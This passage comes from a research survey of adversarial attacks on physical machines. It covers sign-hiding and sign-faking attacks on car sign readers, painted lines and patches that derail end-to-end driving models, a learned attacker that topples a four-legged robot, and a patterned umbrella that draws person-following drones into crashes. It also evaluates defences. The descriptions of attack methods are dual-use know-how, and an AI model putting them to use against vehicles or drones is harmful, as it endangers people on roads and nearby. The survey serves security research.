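The original attack on YOLO v2 never made the car run a sign, although its component-level success rate was 71.2%. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 was more effective at making the car run signs, with a component-level rate of only 62.3%. The distances at which an attack works can matter more than how often it works overall.

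Some attacks on a detector do cause crashes in simulation, despite the stop-sign results. Wang and colleagues also tested a published attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original attack and in 82% with a redesigned version. The original stop-sign attacks failed because their designers had not considered the tracker or the brakes. Carlini and colleagues' objection to testing a defence without an adaptive attacker applies here too, even though nobody designed the tracker as a defence.

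### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers have tested attacks on production cars since at least 2019. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested altered speed-limit signs on a car whose software they had no access to. They generated about 1,500 signs using their own models, showed them on a television screen to a camera connected to a different model, and kept about 100 of the best, then chose a smaller set by hand to print. On a test track, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those that did worked on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h.

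The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had already passed a strict selection, not to altered signs in general. Morgulis and colleagues recorded the sign reader's output but not whether the car changed its speed. They counted a sign as a success when the car read the wrong number or when the sign reader froze for about a minute, and as a failure when the car showed no reaction.

Fortune (2020) reported that the security company McAfee had fooled a Tesla with an altered speed sign in a test. The trick worked only if a driver-assistance function came on at a certain point in the sequence. A newer camera system from the supplier Mobileye did not have the same weakness. Test results can therefore go out of date quickly, and results from one car are weak evidence about others.

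Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), much the same team as in the stop-sign study, later ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits (one could do both), so there were five functions to attack. The team built three published hiding attacks on each of two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and function. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, and counted an attack as successful when the car failed to display the sign at the time a driver would need it.

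The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked all three times in each of the other two, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfers between academic models.

Both successful attacks were against the same car's stop-sign function, and they had reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had used it successfully on another commercial car. The academic results correctly predicted that at least some products have such a weakness, but they were wrong about its size and about which attack would work best.

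The tests ran each combination only three times, so they could easily have missed attacks that work some of the time. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate assumes that one model represents its whole brand. The tests also checked only the dashboard display, not braking. All four cars rely on a driver, so they are a poor guide to robotaxis, which usually carry more sensors and sometimes fail without any attacker.

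When a car did not react to an altered sign, one team counted a failure and the other a success. The difference between the 6.67% and Morgulis and colleagues' 40% therefore does not show that cars became more robust between the two studies.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory went beyond ordinary tracking, which keeps an object for at most about three seconds. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign for the whole minute and cleared or updated their displays only as they passed its position, a behavior Wang and colleagues call *spatial memorization*.

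It makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose that a car has $n$ opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To hide a real sign, the attacker must succeed every time:

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^{\,n}.$$

To fake a sign, the attacker needs only one success. The chance of failing every time is $(1-p)^n$, so

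$$P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^{n}.$$

With $n = 20$ opportunities per approach, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each opportunity succeeds in about 12% of approaches, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each succeeds in about 88%.

A slower car has more opportunities to store a sign. If the car needs one second to store a sign that it can detect from 50 metres away, it has about 22 opportunities at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. A hiding attack with $p = 0.9$ would succeed about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. The slow driving in the parking-structure tests may therefore have made the cars look more robust than they would be on the road.

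In practice, $p$ also changes with distance. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but it never hides a sign and always fakes one. They replaced $p^n$ with a product of the success rates measured at different distances, and applied this to the three hiding attacks when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Average success fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one attack, 47.5% to 5.2% for another, and 87.1% to 45.1% for the strongest.

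These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. But successive images share the same light, the same print and nearly the same angle, so an attack that works in one image is likely to work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the 20 opportunities would amount to one, and the attacks in the example would hide a sign 90% of the time and fake one 10% of the time. If the 20 behaved like four independent groups, the attacks would hide a sign 66% of the time and fake one 34% of the time. Correlation therefore makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one. The two successful combinations in the commercial tests suggest that the correlation is strong, because with 22 independent opportunities per run, an attack would need to work about 99% of the time at each one to have an even chance of succeeding in all three runs.

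Spatial memorization can't fully explain why the commercial cars resisted attack. The one car that did not memorize signs withstood every attack, while the car that failed twice did memorize them. Most of the patterns may have failed because the cars' detectors differed from the ones the team had used to design them.

Some evidence suggests that faking signs is easier than hiding them on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake signs on cars from two leading brands, with ten passes in each scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of passes. This fits the formula, but the attack was newer than those in the hiding tests, and the study did not try to hide signs from the same cars. Wang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, since one of the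 attacks they examined has both a hiding version and a faking version. Against six unfamiliar academic detectors, they calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

By the same reasoning, a defence for a car that stores signs can defeat a hiding attack by restoring just one detection, but it must block every detection of a fake sign.

### Cars steered by a single network

Some driving systems have no separate detector or tracker. Instead, an *end-to-end* model turns camera images into driving commands or a planned path, much as an Atari agent turns screen images into joystick moves. The game findings should therefore apply more directly to these systems.

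In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. A human driver would ignore such lines, but they made the models leave their lane and crash. On a right turn, 95.2% of the 600 line patterns tried by the most effective search method caused a collision. On a straight road, 7.5% did, and the car sometimes got back on course, apparently because its training had included starts from slightly wrong positions. On a left turn, almost every pattern sent the car into the opposite lane, but none caused a collision. The search used each result to choose which patterns to try next, so a random line would do far less harm.

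In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran attacks on small physical research cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. One network turns the camera image into a target point, and a simple rule turns that point into a steering command. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. For most of the attacks, the attacker had already broken into the car's software. The table shows, in the car's own control units, how far the steering departed from its average in normal driving.

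| Attack | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.083 | 74.8% |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.196 | 1.2% |
| FGSM | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | none |
| Camera image replaced with a synthetic one | 0.342 | 0.8% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Steering commands replaced | 0.723 | 0.3% |

FGSM and PGD, both standard attacks on game agents, also disturbed the steering of a physical car, but with much larger changes to the image than in the Atari studies. Nguyen and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1 on the network's normalised inputs, or about 57 of the 255 grey levels, compared with 1 to 3 in typical Atari tests. Random noise also had a substantial effect on the car, whereas it does almost nothing to an Atari agent at the usual limits.

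In the PGD test, the car's own computer calculated the attack while driving, which increased the processing time per image by 3,360%. Some of the steering error may therefore have come from acting on old images. A simulator that pauses while the attacker calculates would not have had this delay. Much of what the attack added to each image was also random noise, because it started from a random change and then took ten small steps that together could cover only a tenth of the permitted distance.

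The projected lane lines matter most for cars with secure software, because the attacker needs only a projector and a view of the road. The lines disturbed the steering about as much as FGSM did. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger vehicles with several kinds of sensor, and they did not measure lane departures or crashes. Boloor and colleagues' experiments suggest that steering deviation is a reasonable proxy for lane departures but a poor one for crashes. The patterns that changed the steering most put the car in the wrong lane on both left and right turns but caused collisions only on right turns.

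More recent studies of end-to-end driving examine more than a single wrong command. *AD$^2$* (2026) simulates interference with the camera, such as blur caused by sound waves and coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic signals. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker tries to divert the car onto another route rather than crash it. Another vehicle carries a misleading pattern, which has to keep influencing the car through many rounds of perception, planning and control. The study tests the attack in CARLA and on a small physical car.

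*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks newer planners that generate possible paths and score them. On one recorded drive, adding a patch to the scene raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, though a handful of scenes could account for that rise. For one of the planners, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches never made either planner leave the road or drive the wrong way, as the painted lines had often done to the older models. A monitor that only checks whether the car is in its lane would therefore have missed these failures.

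## Do attacks designed in simulation work on physical robots and drones?

Robots and drones allow a closer comparison with game agents than most cars do. Many run a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so researchers can attack the same policy in simulation and on the physical machine. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried related attacks on an unusually wide range of systems in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*: Atari games, MuJoCo figures, a driving simulator and a small physical robot.

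### From Pong to a toy robot

The simulated agents played *Pong* and the racing game *Enduro*, controlled HalfCheetah and Hopper, and drove in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Pan and colleagues attacked each of them with FGSM and with a black-box method that estimates the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and measuring the effect on the output. For an 84 by 84 pixel image, the black-box method takes 14,112 queries per frame, which is too slow to use on a moving agent. A more practical attack computes a single perturbation from the first 60 frames and adds it to every later frame.

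The table gives the reward over 500 frames. The limit is the largest change to any one value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Limit | No attack | FGSM | Black-box, every frame | Black-box, one fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,711 | 1,719 |
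| TORCS | 0.1 | 571 | 6 | 15 | 28 |

All three attacks worked in all five environments. FGSM removed 99% of the reward in TORCS and 45% in Hopper, but the perturbation limit was ten times as high in TORCS, so the difference doesn't show that driving agents are more fragile. The fixed perturbation is the most relevant to physical attacks, because a printed picture also stays the same from frame to frame.

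For the physical test, Pan and colleagues trained an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera, to drive around a closed playground. At each step it could go forward, turn left or turn right. They printed a picture designed to make it choose a bad action, placed the picture in five positions and pointed the robot at it from 50 angles. With the picture straight ahead, the attack succeeded 55% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 50% when the attacker could only query it. In the other positions, the rates were 33–48% and 29–38%, respectively.

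At the lower rates, the attack may have confused the robot as much as controlled it. The rates seem to count single decisions rather than crashes, and a robot that picked one of its three actions at random would choose the attacker's action a third of the time. Pan and colleagues list no result for an ordinary picture in the same place. Their experiment supports the claim that the weakness exists on a physical robot, but the size of that weakness can't be compared with the rewards lost in the simulators.

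In simulation, Pan and colleagues also changed the physics instead of the observations, altering body masses or road conditions by up to 10%. A learned attacker could bring Hopper almost exactly into a chosen state, such as tipping over, but in TORCS it came only slightly closer to its target than random search did. They consider such attacks more realistic than observation perturbations because the attacker needs no access to the software, but they did not test them on the robot.

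### Making a walking robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran the same attack on a simulated and a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They studied two walking controllers. The first, used for experiments in simulation, is a simple network that senses only the robot's own body. The second also senses the terrain and rarely failed in practice. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, used it there.

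The attacker is itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the same observations as the controller and, 50 times a second, can alter the walking commands, the robot's estimate of its own orientation and the forces on its feet. Training looks for the attacker's weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(-\mathbb{1}_{t}+r^{\text{aux}}_{t}\big)\right]-\lambda\prod_{i}\lVert W_i\rVert_\infty .$$

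Here $\mathbb{1}_t$ is 1 until the robot fails, so the attacker loses a point at every step before the fall. The attacker earns the auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}$ for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints, which gives it a signal to learn from before it first makes the robot fall. The last term, where $W_i$ are the weights of layer $i$ of the attacker's network, keeps the attack smooth.

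When Shi and colleagues instead gave the attacker the controller's own reward with the sign reversed, as in the earlier MuJoCo attacks, the attacker failed to make the robot fall. It could earn reward at every step by making the robot walk badly, but it earned nothing for a fall. The method of training an attacker carried over from MuJoCo, but the attacker's objective had to change.

The smoothness term was also a response to the physical world. Without it, the attacker flips its false signals back and forth between their extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do. For a network $f$ with common activation functions such as ReLU,

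$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_\infty \le \Big(\prod_i \lVert W_i\rVert_\infty\Big)\,\lVert x-y\rVert_\infty .$$

When the product is small, a small change in the robot's situation can cause only a small change in the attack. Shi and colleagues also limited how fast each signal could change. It could move by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02-second step, so it needed at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

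The limits on the size of the attacks were based on experience with robots in the field. The attacker could command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second in any direction, falsify the orientation estimate by up to 3 degrees and push the feet with up to 15 newtons. Even on a flat indoor floor, ANYmal's orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees. Within these limits, no single type of attack made the competition controller fail, but any two together did.

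Shi and colleagues combined false commands with orientation errors on the real robot. With errors of up to 3 degrees, it lost its balance, and the team stopped the test before the robot hit the ground. It stayed up when they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees. The simulated robot also fell at 3 degrees but not at 2.

This is rare evidence that the size of a weakness can transfer, as well as its existence. The match is coarse, since a real threshold anywhere between 2 and 3 degrees would have given the same result, and it covers only one robot on flat ground. The controller had also already transferred successfully from simulation to this robot, so the simulated physics was presumably good.

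The team tested pushing forces only in simulation, because they had no way to reproduce a sequence of exact forces, each applied to a chosen foot at a chosen moment, on a physical robot. For safety, they also tested attacks on uneven ground only in simulation, where the attacker learned to turn the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall. The physical evidence therefore covers false signals inside the robot's software, but not designed sequences of kicks, slips or stumbles.

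Shi and colleagues conclude that the robot has a non-negligible risk of such failures in ordinary use, because real orientation errors can be just as large. But the size of the errors alone doesn't establish this risk, because they would also have to occur in a harmful order and coincide with harmful commands.

### Repair and renewed attack

Experiments on the simpler controller suggest that harmful sequences seldom arise by chance. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same 100-newton limit made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Only three succeeded, and under their attacks the robot stayed up an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds under a learned attacker slowed to a human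 pace.

A team that finds a weakness this way can use the attacker to repair the controller. In one experiment, the first attacker could push the robot sideways in only one direction. Shi and colleagues kept training the controller under this attack, then trained a new attacker that could push both ways. The new attacker toppled the repaired robot, mostly by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not use. In a similar experiment, a second round of repair made the robot more resistant to pushes in both directions.

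They repaired the competition controller in the same way, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attack 5% of the time. New attackers then failed to topple the robot, both in simulation and in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The repaired controller also kept the real robot upright on a wet, slippery whiteboard, where the robot soon lost its balance with the original controller. The repaired controller's average speed error on four kinds of terrain stayed within 0.01 metres per second of the original's.

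This is a stronger test than most defences receive, because the new attackers trained against the repaired controller. But each training run tends to settle on one strategy, so even if the attacks fail, the controller may still have a weakness that none of the runs found. The attackers also did not alter the controller's 208 measurements of ground height, which Shi and colleagues expect to be vulnerable too. In simulation, the same method also defeated a four-legged robot whose controller is not learned and plans its steps from an explicit physical model.

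### Drones that follow people

A drone that follows a person usually combines a learned vision model with a conventional flight controller, so attacking it is more like attacking a car's sign detector than attacking an Atari agent.

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) flew a small drone carrying printed patterns in front of a second drone to try to draw it along a path they had chosen. The second drone was on average 0.57 metres from that path when it followed a person with no attacking drone present, 0.47 metres when only the attacking drone was present, and 0.34 metres when both were. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the last figure partly to the route the person happened to take. The path was only a metre wide, so an average error of 0.47 metres is loose control. Drag from the patterns also limited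 the attacking drone's speed, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers paste patterns into stored images.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked commercial drones that follow a person. Many of these drones estimate distance from the person's size in the image and move to keep that size constant. The attack uses a patterned umbrella that makes the tracker lock on to a smaller area, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away. The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches, because each movement changes what the camera sees.

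Xie and colleagues first tested patterns against four open tracking models, with full knowledge of each. For safety, someone carried the drone by hand towards the umbrella until the tracked area regained its original size. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but the tests started from 6 to 12 metres away, so in some the drone was already in range. Of the six patterns, only the two that the team had optimised to keep working as the drone approached brought it within half a metre, and they did so every time.

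The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowledge of their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Both follow from only about 2 metres away. With only ten flights per drone, six crashes are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Xie and colleagues told the manufacturers before publishing.

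In ten tests with a plain black umbrella, none of the drones reacted, so the attack umbrella did not work merely by hiding the person. A different pattern with similar brightness also failed. The reported controls don't include an ordinary printed picture, which would have shown how much optimising the pattern contributed.

The successful pattern was built on one of the four open models and worked on all three drone products, while the patterns built on the other models worked on none. It fooled the other open models only 18.2% of the time by a strict frame-by-frame measure, so tests between those models gave little indication that it would work on the drones. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, by contrast, attacks that often worked between academic models rarely worked on cars. Attack transferability between academic models can therefore make products look either safer or more vulnerable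 than they are, although the two studies measured it differently.

The ranking of the patterns carried over to the drones better, since the pattern that transferred best between open models was also the one that fooled the drones. It succeeded 42.0% of the time against the model used to design it. A version optimised for an approaching drone succeeded 78.7% of the time, but patterns of that type transferred less well.

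### Flight controllers that learned in simulation

The physical system most similar to a MuJoCo agent is a drone whose flight controller learned by reinforcement learning. The evidence is scarcest for flight tests of such controllers under deliberate attack, and recent attack studies still use only simulation. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulate an attacker who changes a drone's commands after the policy issues them. With one of four commands corrupted, an ordinary learned controller completed about 40% of missions. A controller designed to withstand false sensor readings completed about 50%, and one with an added network that corrects the commands completed 95%. With all four corrupted, the first two completed none and the third completed 67%. Even within one simulator, a defence against sensor attacks did little against an attack on commands. Salehi and Pattabiraman leave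 tests on real drones for future work.

Much of the physical evidence comes from drone racing, but it concerns accidental faults rather than attacks. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that beat three human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, reaching 100 km/h. A small network, trained in simulation, turned the drone's estimated position and motion into motor commands. The team tested several such networks, running each 100 times in simulation while varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. Real lap times closely matched the simulated averages, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator left out errors in the camera-based position estimate. All the networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs. On the real drone, the most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), while another completed five of seven and crashed twice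 when the acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's range.

Electrical interference also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images in ten recorded flights. Two of the flights ended in crashes, but the drone once completed the course with half its images corrupted. Its software discards features that don't fit the expected positions of the gates. An attacker could design a false image that does fit, so surviving random corruption is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The drone could not detect other aircraft, and flew into a competitor during a four-drone race.

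*SkyDreamer* (2025) reports that another learned racing drone succeeded in all five flights on each of three small tracks, excluding one aborted flight. Five successes on a track are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Success on an open track also may not extend to a cluttered one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* that most racing research has used tracks without obstacles, and that obstacles often lead to low success rates in real flight.

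A learned controller can also fail on a real drone because its training was too uniform. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), racing drones flew better as the variation in their simulated training fell from 30% to 10%, but those trained with no variation could not pass through the gates. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), a policy trained under fixed gravity could not hold its altitude on a real drone because the simulator had modelled the thrust inaccurately. A policy trained under varying gravity raised its commanded thrust by up to 30% and reached its goal.

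More realistic training conditions don't always help. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained simulated drones in five wind conditions, from no wind to detailed models of the atmosphere, and tested them in winds of up to 12 metres per second. Drones trained with simple random gusts performed best in every kind of test wind. The force available to correct a drone's motion limited its robustness more than the realism of its training did. A conventional controller never crashed in these tests.

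Tests of learned controllers on real drones have used much gentler wind. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) reports flights of a small Crazyflie drone at 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second, and others with a load one-fifth of its mass. Its position errors averaged 6 to 9 centimetres, compared with 10 to 15 without in-flight adaptation. *WAND* (2026) reports better navigation among obstacles in wind from indoor fans, but leaves for later systematic tests in wind that varies from place to place, as it does between buildings.

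## Does a higher robustness score in simulation mean a safer machine?

Robots and cars encounter glare, dirt and poor light far more often than attacks. A defence such as the smoothness penalty, which kept a *Pong* agent at full score under attack, would be much more useful if it also helped in these conditions. Tests on Atari agents suggest that such defences often don't, and adversarial training did more harm than good on one physical robot.

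### Atari agents and ordinary changes to the picture

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the picture in six ways that require no knowledge of the agent: altering the brightness and contrast, blurring the picture, rotating it by 1.4 to 5 degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two, tilting its perspective slightly, and adding compression artefacts. In the five games she tested, these changes generally did about as much damage to ordinary agents as a strong designed attack. In *JamesBond*, a change in brightness and contrast removed 91% of the achievable score, compared with 45% for the designed attack.

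She then tested two defences in *Pong* and *BankHeist*: the smoothness penalty and RADIAL, a related method based on bounds on the network's output. At the same strengths, most changes cut every agent's score by 88% to 100%, however it was trained. Blur was the exception, and the smoothness penalty helped against it. In *BankHeist*, blurring the picture cut the ordinary agent's score by 98% but had almost no effect on the score of the agent trained with the penalty.

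The evidence against the defences comes from varying the strength of each change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3 to 20 grey levels out of 255, the performance of the adversarially trained agents collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's barely fell. The defended agents also did worse than the ordinary agent under changes in contrast, rotation and compression, over a wide range of strengths.

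Her explanation concerns spatial frequency. Designed attacks mostly add fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next, whereas brightness and contrast affect broad areas. Training against fine detail can leave an agent exposed to broad changes, as a linear example shows. Suppose that an agent's preference for "up" over "down" depends on each pixel $i$ with weight $w_i$. FGSM with step $\epsilon$, and a uniform change in brightness of size $\beta$ in the harmful direction, reduce the preference by

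$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\Big| .$$

The earlier *Pong* agent prefers "up" by 0.3 and changes its choice at an FGSM step of 0.0075. If half of its total weight is positive and half is negative, a uniform change in brightness has no effect. A defended agent with the same preference but only a quarter of the total weight would need an FGSM step of 0.03. If its weights all have the same sign, a uniform brightness change of 0.03, or about eight grey levels, would also change its choice. The defended agent is safe against every change within its limit, including brightness, but beyond that limit a brightness change can alter its choice without affecting the ordinary agent.

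An agent limited to weak responses to each pixel probably has to combine evidence from large areas of the image, which would make it depend more on overall brightness. This would also explain the result for blur, which removes fine detail. However, Korkmaz measured the frequencies in the disturbances, not the frequencies each agent relies on, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### A robot that follows its operator

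Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested the drawbacks of such training on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network detects hand gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following. Another maps 541 laser distance measurements to one of seven movements.

One version of the gesture network was trained without protection against altered images, and two others were trained to withstand changes of up to 1 and 2 grey levels. Accuracy on unaltered validation images fell from 98.4% without protection to 92.8% at 1 grey level and 71.9% at 2. Over seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, the robot wrongly switched mode twice with each of the first two versions and 18 times with the third. Training against changes of two grey levels, which people can't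 see, was enough to make the robot unreliable.

For the following network, Lechner and colleagues used a generalisation of adversarial training called *safety-domain training*. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_i} L\big(z_i, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training error. In the second, each $D_i$ is a set of possible inputs, $z_i$ is the acceptable output for all of them, and $\lambda$ weights the worst error in each set. Here the sets contained laser readings with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead, and every movement that didn't go forward was acceptable. Training continued until a calculated bound guaranteed that the network met the requirement.

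| Condition under which the robot must not go forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams detect an obstacle | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam detects an obstacle | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam, and a wider range of readings from the others | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Of the four networks, only the one without a guarantee completed every scenario. However, a designed laser pattern could make it output "forward" when a large object was 10 centimetres away. The other three were immune to this attack.

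Lechner and colleagues sort the new mistakes by where they occur. A *transient* error affects an isolated input whose near neighbours the network handles correctly. A *conditional* error is concentrated in one region of the inputs, and a *systematic* error affects all of them. They prove that safety-domain training tends to produce conditional errors. If training stops once the worst error inside the safety domains is below $\delta$, and the network can't fit the rest of the data to better than $\delta$, then

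$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x\in \textstyle\bigcup_i D_i\big]\;\le\;\delta\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x\notin \textstyle\bigcup_i D_i\big].$$

The second inequality follows almost directly from the assumption, so its proof is less informative than the further argument that the extra errors should lie close to the edges of the domains. The robot's behaviour fits this argument. With the two looser requirements, it failed only when moving forward around boxes, in a narrow hallway and at a gate, where it had to pass close to obstacles. The gesture errors, by contrast, were spread over all the scenarios, as expected of transient errors.

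With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven successes and five could be due to chance. That is less likely because whenever a network failed a scenario, every network with stricter requirements failed it too. A more serious limitation is that nobody attacked the robot during the scenarios, so they measure how much protection reduces performance but not how well it works against an attack. A robot that gets stuck in a hallway may still be preferable to one that an attacker can drive into its operator.

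### Do newer training methods remove the cost?

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tried five improvements across 456 models. The improvements included larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and adversarial weight perturbation (which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training).

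The driving tests used VISTA, a simulator based on recorded driving data. The networks learned from summer and winter roads, and each then drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. None of the networks trained against the larger image changes drove safely. Adversarial training also worsened performance in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn, so it did not produce more general robustness.

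The study concludes that the accuracy lost still outweighs the robustness gained "by an order of magnitude". But this figure compares the harm from adversarial training only with the single-digit improvements that the newer techniques add, and leaves out most of what adversarial training gains under attack. The gesture recognition results show the difference this omission makes. In that test, the attack changed each pixel by up to eight grey levels, and Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new images to approximate real use.

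| Network and training | Correct under attack | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, adversarial (2 levels) | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| Largest vision transformer, ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Largest vision transformer, adversarial (8 levels) with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image network, rose 53 points under attack but fell 17.5 points on ordinary images. The largest transformer gained 69 points under attack and lost no accuracy on ordinary images. It was still about five points less accurate than the best ordinary network, a smaller transformer with 94.1%, so an owner who expects no attacks would choose the smaller one. But the result suggests that the large loss of accuracy in the 2021 study came partly from the networks and methods it used.

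The results for robot navigation are less encouraging. The two looser safety requirements reduced accuracy by six to eight points, and even the widest networks recovered only a little of that loss. No network with a guarantee reached 80% accuracy, which the earlier robot tests suggested was necessary. The follow-up did not run any of its networks on a physical robot.

### Training under varied conditions

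Another kind of robust training is standard practice for real robots. *Domain randomization* varies the simulator's settings $\xi$, such as friction, mass or lighting, from one training episode to the next, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[G(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

Adversarial training optimises for worst-case performance instead of average performance. Some methods fall between the two and maximise average performance over, for example, the worst tenth of episodes. He and Xu (2026) argue in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, that such caution helps when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily.

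Several of the reported successes are on physical machines. A detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures and lighting located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Policies trained in simulation with random friction, mass and delays pushed real objects without further training. A robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training in a simulator that widened the ranges of its random settings as the policy improved.

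The method protects only against the variation that engineers include. As *Physical AI* points out, even a simulator that adjusts its own ranges can't adjust a parameter that nobody chose to randomize. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that walked successfully only after engineers also improved the simulated motors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of two-legged robots, warns that narrow ranges may not cover the real machine and that broad ones can make a policy overcautious or unstable.

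*GzDRL* (2026) tests a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. Varying the mass, inertia and motor delays by up to 10% during training lowered the average training reward from 428 to 398, but raised the reward from 440 to 643 in 1,000 test episodes with the same variation. This shows that the policy learned to handle the disturbances it trained on, but a simulator score of this kind can't show that a real drone's mass, inertia and motor delays would stay within those ranges.

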